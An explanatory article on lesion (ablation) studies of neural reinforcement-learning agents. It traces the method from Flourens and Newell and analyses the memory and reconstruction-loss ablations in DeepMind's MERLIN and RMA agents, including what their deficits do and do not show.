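# Lesion studies of neural agents: what removing memory or reconstruction objectives shows about the causes of behaviour

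## What is a lesion study of a neural agent?

A lesion study is an experiment in which a researcher removes or disables one part of a system and measures how the system's behaviour changes. The method comes from physiology, where the parts were regions of an animal's brain. Machine-learning researchers apply it to neural agents, which are programs that use artificial neural networks to choose actions based on observations. In these agents, the part may be a memory store or a training objective. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word "ablation" for what neuroscientists mostly call a "lesion".

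Lesion studies are appealing because it is hard to tell how a neural network works by inspecting it. Its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than chosen individually by engineers. Removing a part and running the agent again is comparatively easy, but working out what the result means is harder. An example with a particular agent and task helps show why.

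### The agent and its task

The agent learns from reward, through reinforcement learning. At each time step *t* it receives an observation *o*ₜ, usually an image, and produces an action *a*ₜ. The environment then returns a number, the reward *r*ₜ. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable. The aim is to increase the total reward in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

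Suppose an agent starts each episode in front of a coloured square, which is red, green, blue or yellow. It then spends half a minute in another room, picking up apples for small rewards. Finally, it enters a room with four squares, one of each colour, and earns a large reward if it touches the one that matches the square it saw at the start. An agent that picks a square at random succeeds a quarter of the time.

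Nothing in the last room shows which colour came first. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the current observation lacks information the agent needs to choose well. A network that maps only the present image to an action cannot do better than 25% here, however long it trains, unless the agent can record the colour through its own actions, for instance by always standing on the left after a red square. Two mechanisms can carry information from the first room to the last.

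The older mechanism is a recurrent state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

The new state depends on the old state and the new observation. The most familiar version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), uses learned "gates" to control how much of the old state is kept at each update. The state has a fixed size, perhaps 256 numbers, whether the episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand. For the state to carry the colour to the last room, training has to find gate settings that preserve it through every update during the apple-picking.

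An external memory is a store with many separate rows. At each step the network writes a new row, *m*ᵢ, which summarises what is going on at that moment, and the earlier rows stay as they were. To read, the network produces a list of numbers called a key, *k*, and the memory compares the key with every row. A common measure of similarity, *s*ᵢ, is the cosine of the angle between *k* and *m*ᵢ, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The similarities become weights that add up to one:

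*w*ᵢ = exp(β*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*s*ⱼ)

and the result of the read is the weighted sum of the rows, Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ. The number β sets how sharply the read favours the best match. Take three rows with similarities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and let β be 5. The weights come out at about 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, so the read returns something very close to the first row. It is a blend, where an ordinary database would return the single best match, because a blend changes smoothly as the key changes. The learning algorithm needs that smoothness to work out in which direction to adjust the key.

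With such a memory, the colour no longer has to survive hundreds of updates, because it can stay unchanged in a row written at the start. This works only if the row contains the colour, the key produced in the last room resembles that row more than the hundreds written among the apples, and the part of the network that chooses actions uses what is retrieved. Training has to produce all of this, and the only reward that depends on the colour comes at the end.

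This is the usual reason for an auxiliary loss. A loss is a number that training tries to make small, and an auxiliary loss is an extra one, added to the reward objective in order to shape what the network represents internally:

*L* = *L*(reward) + λ*L*(auxiliary)

where λ sets how much the extra term counts. A reconstruction loss is one kind. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the observation from the agent's internal state, and the loss measures the error, for example as the squared difference between the true and rebuilt images, pixel by pixel. If the internal state leaves out the colour of the square, the rebuilt square comes out the wrong colour and the loss goes up at once. The network thus gets a reason to encode the colour half a minute before any reward depends on it. A contrastive predictive loss (CPC) pursues a similar end without rebuilding anything: it trains the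 internal state to pick out the observation that really came next from a set of false ones.

### What counts as a lesion

It is tempting to think of a lesion as the act of removal. For the purposes of inference it is a comparison, between the full agent, with every component in place, and an altered agent that differs from it in one part. The deficit is the difference between their expected scores:

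deficit = E[score of full agent] − E[score of lesioned agent]

The E stands for an average over episodes and training runs. Scores vary between episodes because some are harder than others, and between training runs because each run starts from random weights and explores at random. A gap between one full agent and one lesioned agent may therefore be due only to chance, so researchers repeat the training from several random starting points, called seeds.

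Suppose the full agent picks the right square 95% of the time and an agent without external memory picks it 40% of the time, a deficit of 55 percentage points. Guessing would score 25%, so the full agent scores 70 points above chance, and the lesion removes nearly four-fifths of that advantage. The comparison with chance shows that the lesioned agent kept some useful trace of the colour, because it still scores 15 points above guessing. A deficit can also be zero or negative, since some parts don't help with a given task and a few make performance worse.

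The formula leaves open when the removal happens, and this changes what the deficit measures. In removal before training, the experimenter leaves the part out and trains a new agent from scratch without it. In damage after training, the experimenter takes a finished agent, disables the part (by feeding zeros in place of its output, for instance) and tests the agent with no further learning. If *A* is the design of the full agent and *c* the part in question, the two deficits are:

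D(before) = E[score of train(*A*)] − E[score of train(*A* without *c*)]

D(after) = E[score of train(*A*)] − E[score of train(*A*) with *c* disabled]

D(before) measures how much the part contributes to learning, by comparing the best solutions that training finds with and without it. D(after) measures how much the finished agent relies on the part. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that an agent trained with an external memory learns to store the colour only there and scores 95%. Disabling the memory after training drops the score to 30%, so D(after) is 65 points. An agent trained without the memory learns to carry the colour in its recurrent state and scores 90%, so D(before) is 5 points. An experimenter who correctly measured only D(before) could conclude that the memory hardly matters, while one who correctly measured only D(after) could conclude that the agent depends on it almost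 entirely.

Conversely, an agent might rely on a memory early in training, when its recurrent state is still useless, and stop using it as the recurrent state improves. Removing the memory before training would then greatly reduce the agent's performance, but disabling it after training would have very little effect.

Experimenters have a practical reason to damage agents after training, because this needs only some extra test episodes, whereas removing parts before training needs a new training run for every part and every seed. Damage after training also lets them compare each agent with itself, so differences between seeds largely cancel. When a part is removed before training, the full and lesioned agents are trained separately, and experimenters can deal with the resulting differences only by averaging over seeds.

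For an auxiliary loss there is no choice to make. A loss acts on an agent only through the updates that training makes to the weights. In the simplest form each update is

θ ← θ − η∇(*L*(reward) + λ*L*(auxiliary))

where θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Once training stops, θ no longer changes, and the finished agent chooses its actions from θ and its observations alone. Setting λ to zero at that point changes no weight and no action, so the deficit is exactly zero, and this holds even for a loss without which the agent would never have learned the task. The experimenter could delete the decoder as well; if no other part of the agent uses its output, behaviour stays the same. So a researcher who wants to know what a reconstruction loss does has to leave it out from the start, or switch it off partway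 through training and watch whether the agent keeps what it has learned.

The effects of removing a memory and removing a reconstruction loss can therefore be compared fairly only if the experimenter makes both removals before training. The best-known removals of either were done on MERLIN and RMA, two agents that DeepMind researchers described in 2018 and that had both a memory and a reconstruction loss.

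### Where the practice comes from

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens made removing brain tissue a systematic method in the 1820s. Earlier investigators had applied chemicals, electricity or pressure to the brain, but Flourens complained that these methods mixed up local effects with effects further away (Eling and Finger, 2019, *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*). Cutting tissue out seemed to avoid this problem. As pigeons had the cerebellum removed slice by slice, they lost the ability to fly, then to walk, then to stand, yet they still saw a threatened blow and struggled to avoid it. By contrast, according to Flourens's *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System*, a hen without its cerebral lobes stood, walked when pushed and swallowed water poured into its beak, but moved only when something provoked it.

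Scientists immediately disagreed about what such results prove. A committee of the French academy of sciences, with the anatomist Georges Cuvier as its reporter, accepted that removing the lobes abolishes sight and hearing. It rejected Flourens's claim that the lobes are the only organ of sensation, because he had not tested taste or smell and because an animal without lobes still reacted when pricked. Flourens replied with more data from the hen, which lived for six months after the operation under daily observation. Franz Joseph Gall, who had placed the reproductive drive in the cerebellum based on skull shapes, criticised the method itself. He questioned whether anyone could remove one part without affecting its neighbours, and objected that the loss of a function does not show that the missing part was solely responsible for it.

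Gall was wrong about the cerebellum but had a point about lesions. The worry about damage to neighbouring tissue matters less for agents, because a programmer can delete a memory module without changing any other code. Agents also avoid the complications of surgery. Flourens's animals died soon after losing the cerebellum, and *Where did the motor function of the cerebellum come from?* reports that he hoped better operations would let him separate the effects of the missing organ from those complications. Gall's point that losing a function after a lesion does not show the removed part was solely responsible for it applies fully to agents.

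Flourens's experiments on adult birds correspond to damaging a network after training, because the birds had already developed. The match is imperfect because a living brain keeps healing and learning. Flourens found that animals could lose a considerable part of the cerebrum or cerebellum and completely recover functions that had at first disappeared, whereas a network with frozen weights recovers none of the functions it loses.

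Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the word "ablation" to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems, published in 1975. These systems were among the most complicated programs of their day. Raj Reddy, of Carnegie-Mellon University, describes the targets a group of scientists set for them in 1971: connected speech from many speakers, a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and fewer than 10% semantic errors, all within five years. Engineers had designed every component of these programs but could not tell how much each one contributed to the whole, so Newell proposed removing components to find out.

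Newell added the condition that the system must degrade gracefully, meaning that it keeps working, but less well, when a component is missing. Many programs fail this test. If a system crashes whichever part is missing, every lesion produces the same total deficit, and the experimenter learns little more than that each part was connected to the rest. One way to avoid this problem is to replace a component with a cruder one instead of removing it. In the matching task, an experimenter could replace the similarity search with a read from a randomly chosen row. The agent would still receive input of the expected form, so any deficit would reflect the loss of the search rather than a missing signal.

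Paxton (1976), in *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, avoided this problem in a similar way, by varying four design choices that each had a workable alternative. These included whether the system should check context when deciding what to process next, and whether it should work outwards from promising words or go from left to right. Paxton ran all sixteen combinations on 60 simulated utterances each, and analysed both the separate effects of the choices and their interactions, meaning how much the effect of one choice depended on the others.

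Neural networks suit lesion studies better than most hand-written programs because they spread their processing over many units and often keep working when some are removed. In *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, Small (1991) linked the lesioning of computer models to the then-recent ability to build fault-tolerant ones. How much damage a network tolerates varies, however. An agent trained from scratch without a part can learn to compensate, but a trained agent that suddenly loses the part has had no chance to adapt and may fail.

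By then the method was part of machine learning methodology. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, an editorial in the field's main journal, Langley (1988) recommended studying a learning system's components through "lesions", which means running the system with and without a component and measuring the difference in performance. Langley credits neuroscience with the idea in a footnote. He also wanted every score compared with that of a simple strategy, since 91% accuracy is not impressive if always guessing the most common category gives 90%.

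The editorial also recommends factorial designs, in which the experimenter tests all combinations of the factors, as Paxton had done. Langley expected the most surprising results in machine learning to be interactions, either between two components or between a method and the environment in which it learns. Experiments on agents that start from random weights and explore at random also need repeated runs and statistical tests, because such an agent can succeed with one seed and fail with the next, on the same task and with every component in place. Langley thought these precautions would seldom be necessary, because an experimenter completely controls both the program and an artificial environment. That was reasonable for many learning programs of 1988, which gave the same answer whenever they received the same data in the same order.

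## What happened when memory and reconstruction were removed from the MERLIN and RMA agents?

By early 2018, researchers had built several agents with an external memory and trained them on reward alone, so the same signal had to train how an agent acted, what it stored and when it retrieved it. Wayne, Hung and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) that this is a poor way to train an agent to use memory. They showed that such agents failed at simple tasks from psychology, including the children's game of turning over cards to find matching pairs. Their own agent, MERLIN (the Memory, RL, and Inference Network), learns what to store by predicting and reconstructing its observations. To find out which parts of the design mattered, they removed four of them in turn.

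### How MERLIN fills its memory

MERLIN consists of a memory-based predictor, which turns observations into compact records and stores them, and a policy, which reads the records and chooses actions.

At each step the predictor receives an image of 64 × 64 pixels in three colour channels (12,288 numbers), along with the agent's velocity, last action, last reward and, in one task, a written instruction. It compresses all this into a state variable, *z*ₜ, of 200 numbers. Before the observation arrives, the predictor uses its recurrent state and its latest reads from memory to produce the prior, *p*, a probability distribution over possible values of *z*ₜ. After the observation arrives, the predictor corrects the prior to form a second distribution, the posterior, *q*, and draws *z*ₜ from it. The agent then writes *z*ₜ into a new row of the memory and passes a copy to the policy.

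The predictor's loss has three terms:

*L*(predictor) = *L*(reconstruction) + α*L*(return) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

For the reconstruction term, a set of decoders is trained to rebuild every input from *z*ₜ. For the return term, another decoder predicts the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Reconstruction alone weights a pixel of blank wall as heavily as a pixel of the object the agent is looking for, and the return term corrects this by favouring information relevant to reward. The number α, which was 0.2 in the navigation tasks, sets the balance between the two terms. Performance hardly changed over a wide range of α but fell dramatically at the extremes, where *z*ₜ poorly represented either reward or everything else.

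The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose that, for one of the 200 numbers, the prior has a mean of 0 and the posterior has a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. That number adds 2²/2 = 2 to the loss. The KL term is small when the predictor's prediction is right, so minimising it trains the predictor to anticipate what comes next.

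Each memory row also has a second half, which the agent fills in afterwards with a weighted sum of later state variables:

(1 − γ) Σ γ^(*t*′−*t*) *z*ₜ′, summed over all later steps *t*′

With γ at 0.96, the sum mostly covers the next 25 steps, or a little under two seconds. Wayne and colleagues call this retroactive memory updating. It allows a row written just before the agent touches an object to record the result. In a task with good and bad objects, a simple classifier could tell whether the object was good with 93% accuracy from the second half of such a row and with 63% accuracy from the first half.

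Reward trains the policy as usual, but Wayne and colleagues blocked the gradient between the policy and the predictor. Training the policy therefore changes the weights that choose actions, but not the weights that produce *z*ₜ. The policy can read from the memory, but it influences what is stored only by changing what the agent sees. Reward still has some effect on the stored records through the return term.

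Training also used a very short learning window. Recurrent networks learn by backpropagation through time, which traces an error at one step back to the earlier computations that contributed to it. For MERLIN, this stopped after 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, although the longest task ran for six minutes. With such a short window, an agent trained on reward alone cannot use a bad choice at step 500 to improve what the network wrote at step 30. MERLIN does not need that connection because the reconstruction loss improves the record at step 30 directly, and the policy only has to learn to retrieve it at step 500.

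### Memory without a predictor

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with two agents that learn from reward alone. RL-LSTM has the same encoder as MERLIN, followed by an LSTM that chooses actions. RL-MEM adds an external memory. Like MERLIN's, it has 1,350 rows, one for every step of a 90-second episode. Both agents had the same 20-step window.

The main test was navigation. The agent starts at a random place in a newly generated maze of rooms and corridors and looks for a goal worth 10 points. Each time it reaches the goal, it reappears at another random place and has to find the same goal again. It has 90 seconds to do this as many times as it can. Each agent trained on four versions of the task at once: a basic one, one without the skyline that helps with orientation, one with about twice the area, and one with doors that open and close. The average numbers of visits to the goal were as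 follows.

| Version | MERLIN | RL-LSTM | RL-MEM | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Large environment | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Changing doors | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

RL-LSTM and RL-MEM have the same average in every row of the table, to the nearest visit. The standard deviation across ten training runs was about one visit, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the memory, but not one close to MERLIN's lead of 13 visits in the large environment. Of the three agents, only MERLIN got back to the goal faster on later visits. The other two seem to have searched for it from scratch each time, even though RL-MEM had a row in its memory for every step it had taken.

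Wayne and colleagues made RL-MEM's 20-step window up to ten times longer to test whether it had severely limited the agent by cutting the link between a decision and the earlier write to memory. RL-MEM improved on some tasks, including navigation, but it needed much more training and still scored below MERLIN. The longer window did not help at all on a task with three water mazes, where the agent had to remember a hidden platform in each.

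The card game is even stronger evidence that the window was not the only problem. A game lasts 24 moves, and the window in this task covered all of them, so the learning algorithm could trace a successful match back to when the agent first saw the other card. RL-MEM and RL-LSTM still failed, while MERLIN found an optimal strategy.

These comparisons show that adding a memory to a reward-trained agent achieved very little, but they do not show which part of MERLIN made its memory useful. Besides its losses, MERLIN has a second recurrent network, extra read keys and, outside the card game, retroactive updating. The 13 additional visits are the combined effect of the losses and these other components.

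### The four lesions

To take the package apart, Wayne and colleagues used removal before training: they trained new versions of MERLIN, each with something missing. They defined the four lesions like this:

- "No memory": they removed the external memory. The predictor and the policy kept their separate LSTMs but no longer had a shared store.
- "Only return decoder": they removed the observation decoders and the reconstruction costs, fixed the prior as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and removed the KL cost. The posterior network and the return decoder stayed, so the predictor still learned to forecast reward.
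- "No return decoder": they removed return prediction from the predictor. The policy learned a separate estimate of future reward, which the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs in any case.
- "No retroactive memory-update": they removed the second half of each memory row.

Every lesion lowered the final score or slowed learning on all the tasks tested. Removing retroactive updating did the least harm, mainly slowing learning and modestly reducing final performance. MERLIN was "critically sensitive" to the presence of its memory and to the decoding of return and observations together. Wayne and colleagues give these results as learning curves, with no table of final scores, so readers can roughly rank the lesions but can't precisely measure any deficit.

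The memory lesion leaves all the predictor's losses in place, but it removes more than storage, because retroactive updating can't happen without memory rows. The short training window matters too. An LSTM has to learn to preserve information, and errors that travel back only 1.3 seconds do little to directly train it to preserve anything for longer. A longer window raised RL-LSTM's navigation scores, but Wayne and colleagues report no such test for MERLIN without its memory. Some of that lesion's deficit may therefore come from a training scheme that suits an external memory much better than a recurrent state.

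"Only return decoder" is the closest thing in the study to a lesion of reconstruction, but it changes the KL cost and the prior as well as the decoders and their loss. In the full agent, memory shapes the state variable partly through the prior, because the posterior network computes a correction and adds it to the prior's mean and spread. Fixing the prior removes this influence, although the posterior network still receives the memory reads as an input. Without the KL cost, nothing trains the predictor to anticipate its next observation. The lesioned agent is therefore no longer trained to describe the present or to predict what follows, and either loss could explain its poor performance.

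Removing these parts together was sensible because an agent with no observations to reconstruct could make the KL cost very small by leaving most of what it observes out of *z*ₜ. Keeping the cost might therefore have harmed the agent in itself. The study did not include an agent that kept reconstruction but had a fixed prior and no KL cost. Such an agent would have been more informative, because it would have differed from "only return decoder" in reconstruction alone.

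Reconstruction was not sufficient by itself either, because the "no return decoder" agent kept it and still did badly. Other results from the study suggest why. Wayne and colleagues found that the pixels showing the goal had the most effect on MERLIN's return prediction, but not in an agent whose return errors could not alter *z*ₜ. The version of MERLIN that predicted the sharpest images also was not the one that scored highest. A useful record has to contain the details that matter for the task, and an accurate picture may use most of its capacity on other things, such as walls.

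The controls rule out fairly well that MERLIN's advantage came from its blocked gradient, although this feature set the agent apart from almost every other design of the time. Wayne and colleagues let gradients flow from the policy to the state variable, from the policy to the memory, and from the memory to the state variables written into it. None of these changes obviously affected performance on the basic navigation task, and merging the policy into the predictor also made little difference. These results also support the argument for building MERLIN, since letting reward reshape the records after prediction had shaped them brought no visible gain.

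They also tested UNREAL, an earlier DeepMind agent with different auxiliary losses. It did worse than MERLIN and the two reward-trained agents. Having some auxiliary loss is evidently not enough, but UNREAL also has no external memory, so its worse performance could be due to the kind of loss, the lack of memory, or both.

### A simpler agent and a cleaner lesion

In October 2018, a DeepMind group that shared members with the MERLIN team described the Reconstructive Memory Agent, or RMA. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) is mainly about how an agent can learn which of its distant past actions led to a reward. The group needed an agent with a reliable memory for this work, so they simplified MERLIN.

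Like MERLIN, the RMA compresses each observation into a state variable of 200 numbers and writes it to a new memory row. It also uses the state variable to predict the return and to reconstruct the image, the last action and the last reward. But it has no prior or posterior, no KL cost and no retroactive updating. A single network handles both prediction and action, the policy's gradient flows into the state variable, and the learning window covers the whole episode. Removing reconstruction is therefore a much cleaner lesion in the RMA than in MERLIN, because it doesn't also remove a KL cost or learned prior.

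The first test, Passive Visual Match, is the task with coloured squares and apples from the earlier example. The agent faces the first square for five seconds, collects apples worth 5 points each for 30 seconds, and then has five seconds to step onto the pad in front of one of four squares. The matching square earns 10 points and any other earns 1. An agent that always steps onto a randomly chosen pad averages (10 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.25 points from this choice.

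The apples are worth far more than the match. The apple room has 120 places where an apple worth 5 points can appear, each with a probability of 0.3, so an average episode offers 120 × 0.3 × 5 = 180 points in apples. An agent could ignore the coloured squares and still get about 95% of the available reward. Hung and colleagues therefore scored the last phase separately.

They trained three agents, with five runs each:

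- The RMA had both the external memory and the reconstruction loss.
- LSTM+Mem had the external memory but no observation decoders and no reconstruction loss. It still predicted the return from its state variable.
- LSTM had neither. It used the same encoder and a two-layer LSTM like the one in the RMA.

The RMA, LSTM+Mem and LSTM agents all learned to collect apples, so the lesions had not damaged learning in general. Only the RMA learned to choose the matching square. Hung and colleagues describe the LSTM agent as slightly better than chance, but the journal version, *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), calls its performance effectively chance.

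RL-MEM may have failed at navigation because its short backpropagation window kept reward from teaching the network what to store. LSTM+Mem is informative because its window covered the whole episode, so an error in the final choice could pass back through the memory read to the rows written when the agent was in front of the first square. It had a usable memory and a way to learn what to store in it, but it still performed worse than the RMA.

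Hung and colleagues also varied the delay by changing the time spent in the apple room. With no delay, all three agents learned to pick the right square, so even the two without a reconstruction loss could evidently tell the colours apart, reach the pads and learn the matching rule. Those two got worse as the delay grew, while the RMA needed roughly the same number of training episodes at delays of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds. The lesion thus had a fairly specific effect on the agents' ability to use the colour after a delay. This strongly supports the idea that reconstruction helped the RMA to store the colour in a form it could retrieve later. The RMA also learned the task when small photographs replaced the coloured squares.

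The memory reads give similar evidence. At 15 steps per second, the first two phases take 75 + 450 = 525 steps, so step 526 is the first in the room with the four squares. In an example episode, one of the RMA's three read keys at step 526 put nearly all its weight on memory rows from the first few steps, when the agent was facing the original square. This shows which rows the agent was reading as it entered that room, but it is weaker evidence that its choice depended on them. The experimenters could have tested this by blanking those rows in the trained agent and checking whether its choices fell to chance.

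A different learning rate might have narrowed the gap between LSTM+Mem and the RMA. The agents shared their settings, including the learning rate. In the 2018 version, Hung and colleagues compared that rate with four alternatives for the RMA on one harder task and for the LSTM agent on another, and it performed best both times. They did not run this check for LSTM+Mem.

### Where memory and reconstruction were not enough

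The agent always sees the coloured square in Passive Visual Match, but in Active Visual Match the square is hidden in a two-room maze and the agent must look for it in the first five seconds. The RMA failed the active task, as did the other two agents. With the discount factor it had used on the passive task, it scored about 4.5 in the last phase. If it always stepped on a pad, it chose correctly about 39% of the time, since 1 + 9 × 0.39 ≈ 4.5. Hung and colleagues attribute the small advantage over chance to episodes in which the agent happened to see the square.

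The RMA failed because it never learned to search for the square. Searching is rewarded only half a minute later, after the apples have added a lot of noise to the score. Each of the 120 places contributes a variance of 5² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 5.25, for a total of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. A correct match is worth only 9 points more than a wrong one. When the apples were worth nothing, an RMA that gave distant rewards nearly full weight did learn to search. With the apples at their normal value, it succeeded only after Hung and colleagues added their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, which uses strong memory reads to pass credit directly back to the remembered moment.

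In Key-to-Door, by contrast, the agent must pick up a key in the first phase to open a door in the last. It does not need to remember anything to act well, because walking to the door is the best move whether or not it has the key. When the apple rewards varied little, even LSTM agents with neither an external memory nor a reconstruction loss solved the task. The large deficits in Passive Visual Match therefore occurred in a task that requires the agent to carry information across a delay but not to seek it out.

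### The missing agent

Memory and reconstruction can each be present or absent, which gives four possible agents. For Passive Visual Match, the results look like this:

| | With reconstruction loss | Without reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| With external memory | RMA: learned to match | LSTM+Mem: worse than the RMA |
| Without external memory | Not run | LSTM: at or just above chance |

The supplement to the 2018 version and the methods of the 2019 version both list only two comparison agents, LSTM+Mem and LSTM. Neither version includes an agent trained with reconstruction but without external memory.

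This limits what the experiment can show about memory. The top row isolates the effect of reconstruction in an agent with memory, and the right-hand column isolates the effect of memory in an agent without reconstruction. But the RMA and the LSTM agent differ in both respects, so the drop from successful matching to near-chance performance cannot be attributed to removing the memory alone.

The published results are compatible with very different scores for the missing agent, which has reconstruction but no memory. Suppose the RMA scores 10 in the last phase. If the missing agent scored 3.25, removing the memory alone would be enough to reduce the RMA to guessing. If it scored 9, the memory would add only one point once reconstruction was in place.

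The high score is less likely because the reconstruction loss only requires the state variable to describe the current observation at each step. While the agent is among the apples, a state variable that describes apples satisfies the loss completely, so the loss doesn't reward keeping a colour from the previous room. In the RMA, the memory stores the colour. An agent without this memory would have to learn, from the reward at the end, to keep the colour in its LSTM. A clear encoding of the colour at the start might make this easier, and the RMA's whole-episode window would at least make it possible.

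The closest thing to a test is MERLIN's "no memory" lesion, which removed the external memory but kept the reconstruction loss, and seriously impaired performance. This also suggests that the RMA would score low without its memory. But the result does not transfer directly to the RMA, because MERLIN learned through a 20-step window, on different tasks, and lost its retroactive updates along with its memory.

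DeepMind has released the code for the RMA study, which other researchers could start from to train the fourth agent. Another DeepMind team, Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, 2019), ablated a different design, the Memory Recall Agent, and tested it on a wider range of memory tasks.

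## What does it mean when an agent fails without its external memory?

Suppose someone trains the agent that the RMA study left out, which has a reconstruction loss but no external memory, and it picks the matching square 30% of the time, against 95% for the full agent. The 65-point deficit may arise because the agent needs an external memory to remember the colour, but several other things could produce the same deficit, and removing the memory is not enough to distinguish them.

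| Explanation of the deficit | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs information from the past, which the external memory supplied | Keep the first square in view throughout | The deficit disappears |
| The recurrent state is too small | Enlarge the recurrent state of the agent without external memory | Its score rises |
| The learning signal does not reach far enough back | Train the same agent to report the colour at every step | Its score rises with no change in size |
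| The memory eased training but is idle afterwards | Disable the memory in the finished full agent | The score hardly changes |
| The network merely lost weights or inputs | Keep the first square in view throughout | The deficit remains |

These explanations can overlap. For example, if the task depends on the colour, something must also have kept the recurrent state from carrying it, such as the state's limited size or a weak learning signal.

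### Lost information or a worse network

Removing an external memory takes away stored information, along with weights and one of the inputs to the part of the network that chooses actions. If the task requires the agent to remember the first square, keeping that square in view makes the information available without the memory, while the weights and the input are still missing. If removing the memory lowers the score by 65 points when the square is hidden and by 5 points when it is in view, the lost information accounts for about 60 of the 65 points.

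Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built a set of simple video games for comparisons of this kind. Each game has two versions with the same rules, actions and image size. One shows everything relevant and the other hides some of it. They define two quantities:

gap = memory agent's score with full view − its score with partial view

bias = memory agent's score with full view − memory-free agent's score with full view

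A memory agent's partial-view score is therefore the memory-free agent's full-view score, plus the bias, minus the gap. Two of the seven memory designs in the study, GDN and MinGRU, had almost the same average partial-view score (0.469 and 0.471), but GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias was 0.091 lower. GDN was better at recovering hidden information, but something else, perhaps more difficult training, cancelled the benefit.

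For all seven designs, adding a memory lowered scores when there was nothing to remember, even though it also added weights. Removing a memory may therefore make the rest of the network easier to train. If so, the drop in score after removal understates how much the stored information mattered.

Even when a task depends on the past, the agent may need to remember very little. In Mortar Mayhem, a game in *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023), the agent watches ten movement commands and then carries them out in order. In an easier version, the whole list stays visible, so the agent only needs to know how far it has got. An agent without memory failed even at this, but one that was given the number of the current time step managed 9.5 commands out of ten. A researcher who removed the memory from a successful agent in this version would find a large deficit, and might conclude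 that the agent had used its memory to recall the commands, when knowing the time step would have been nearly enough. When the commands appeared only at the start, the time step was no longer enough, and only the agents with memory succeeded.

### Too little room or too weak a learning signal

Remembering one colour out of four takes two bits, and a recurrent state of 256 numbers can hold far more, so the state's size is unlikely to explain failure in the coloured-square task. Size is a more plausible explanation when an agent has to remember the layout of a maze or the positions of many cards. Wang and colleagues found that larger recurrent states tended to narrow the gap in two of their games, based on Battleship and Minesweeper. They suspect that small states represent different histories in the same way, so the agent can't tell them apart.

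An agent that fails because its learning signal is weak can look just like one that fails because its memory is too small. Pleines and colleagues faced this problem when they made Mortar Mayhem endless, adding one command to the list after each success. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, reached 125 commands. A transformer, a network that looks back directly at stored records of earlier steps, reached only 18. Giving the transformer more layers, wider layers or a longer window of past steps did not close the gap.

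They then added an output trained on the correct answers to predict where the agent should move next. With it, the transformer reached 50 commands. The extra output gave the transformer no more room to store information, so a lack of room was probably not its main problem. But 50 is far below 125, and performance swung between 20 and 50 late in training, so the weak signal explains only part of the failure. They tested several other possible causes, but none explained the rest of it.

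An experimenter could do the same with the coloured squares, by training the agent without external memory to name the first colour at every step. If the agent then chose the right square, its recurrent state must have had enough capacity to hold the colour all along.

None of this shows whether the full agent still uses its external memory after training, since the memory may have helped only early on. To find out, the experimenter has to disable the memory in the trained agent.

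### How far to remember and how far to assign credit

The learning signal may have to reach back for two reasons: to teach the agent what to remember, and to teach it which earlier actions led to a reward. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, gave separate definitions of how far back an agent must remember and how far it must assign credit:

- The memory length of a policy is the smallest number *n* such that its choice of action depends only on the last *n* observations and actions.
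- The credit assignment length is the smallest *n* such that the best action yields more total reward over the next *n* steps than any worse action. For a whole task, *n* has to be large enough for every situation that an optimal policy meets.

Two versions of a T-shaped maze separate memory length from credit assignment length. A sign at one end of a corridor shows which way to turn at the other, and the agent receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign. If the episode lasts *T* steps, the memory length is *T*, because the final turn depends on the first observation. The credit assignment length is 1, because the penalty for a wrong step and the reward for the right turn both come immediately.

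In the active version, the sign is one step behind the starting point. The agent should first step back to read it, but the reward for doing so comes only at the end, so both lengths are *T*.

Transformer agents solved the passive maze at every length tested, up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformers could evidently remember a sign for that long, and their scores showed that they reached the junction. Ni and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to credit assignment.

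Passive Visual Match, the coloured-square task, has an estimated memory length equal to the whole episode but an estimated credit assignment length of at most 18 steps. In Active Visual Match, where the agent has to look for the first square, both estimates equal the whole episode. This is consistent with the RMA failing the active task even though it has a working memory. Because the full agent was already close to chance on that task, removing its memory could cause only a small deficit.

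These definitions leave out some of what makes a memory task hard. Credit assignment length covers only actions, and writing to memory doesn't count as one. An agent in the passive task doesn't need to learn to search, but it must still learn to store the colour, and the error that could teach it to do so comes about 450 steps later. The definition also ignores noise from other rewards, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. In their grid version of Passive Visual Match, most of the reward came from apples, and at long delays even the transformers matched the colour only slightly more often than chance.

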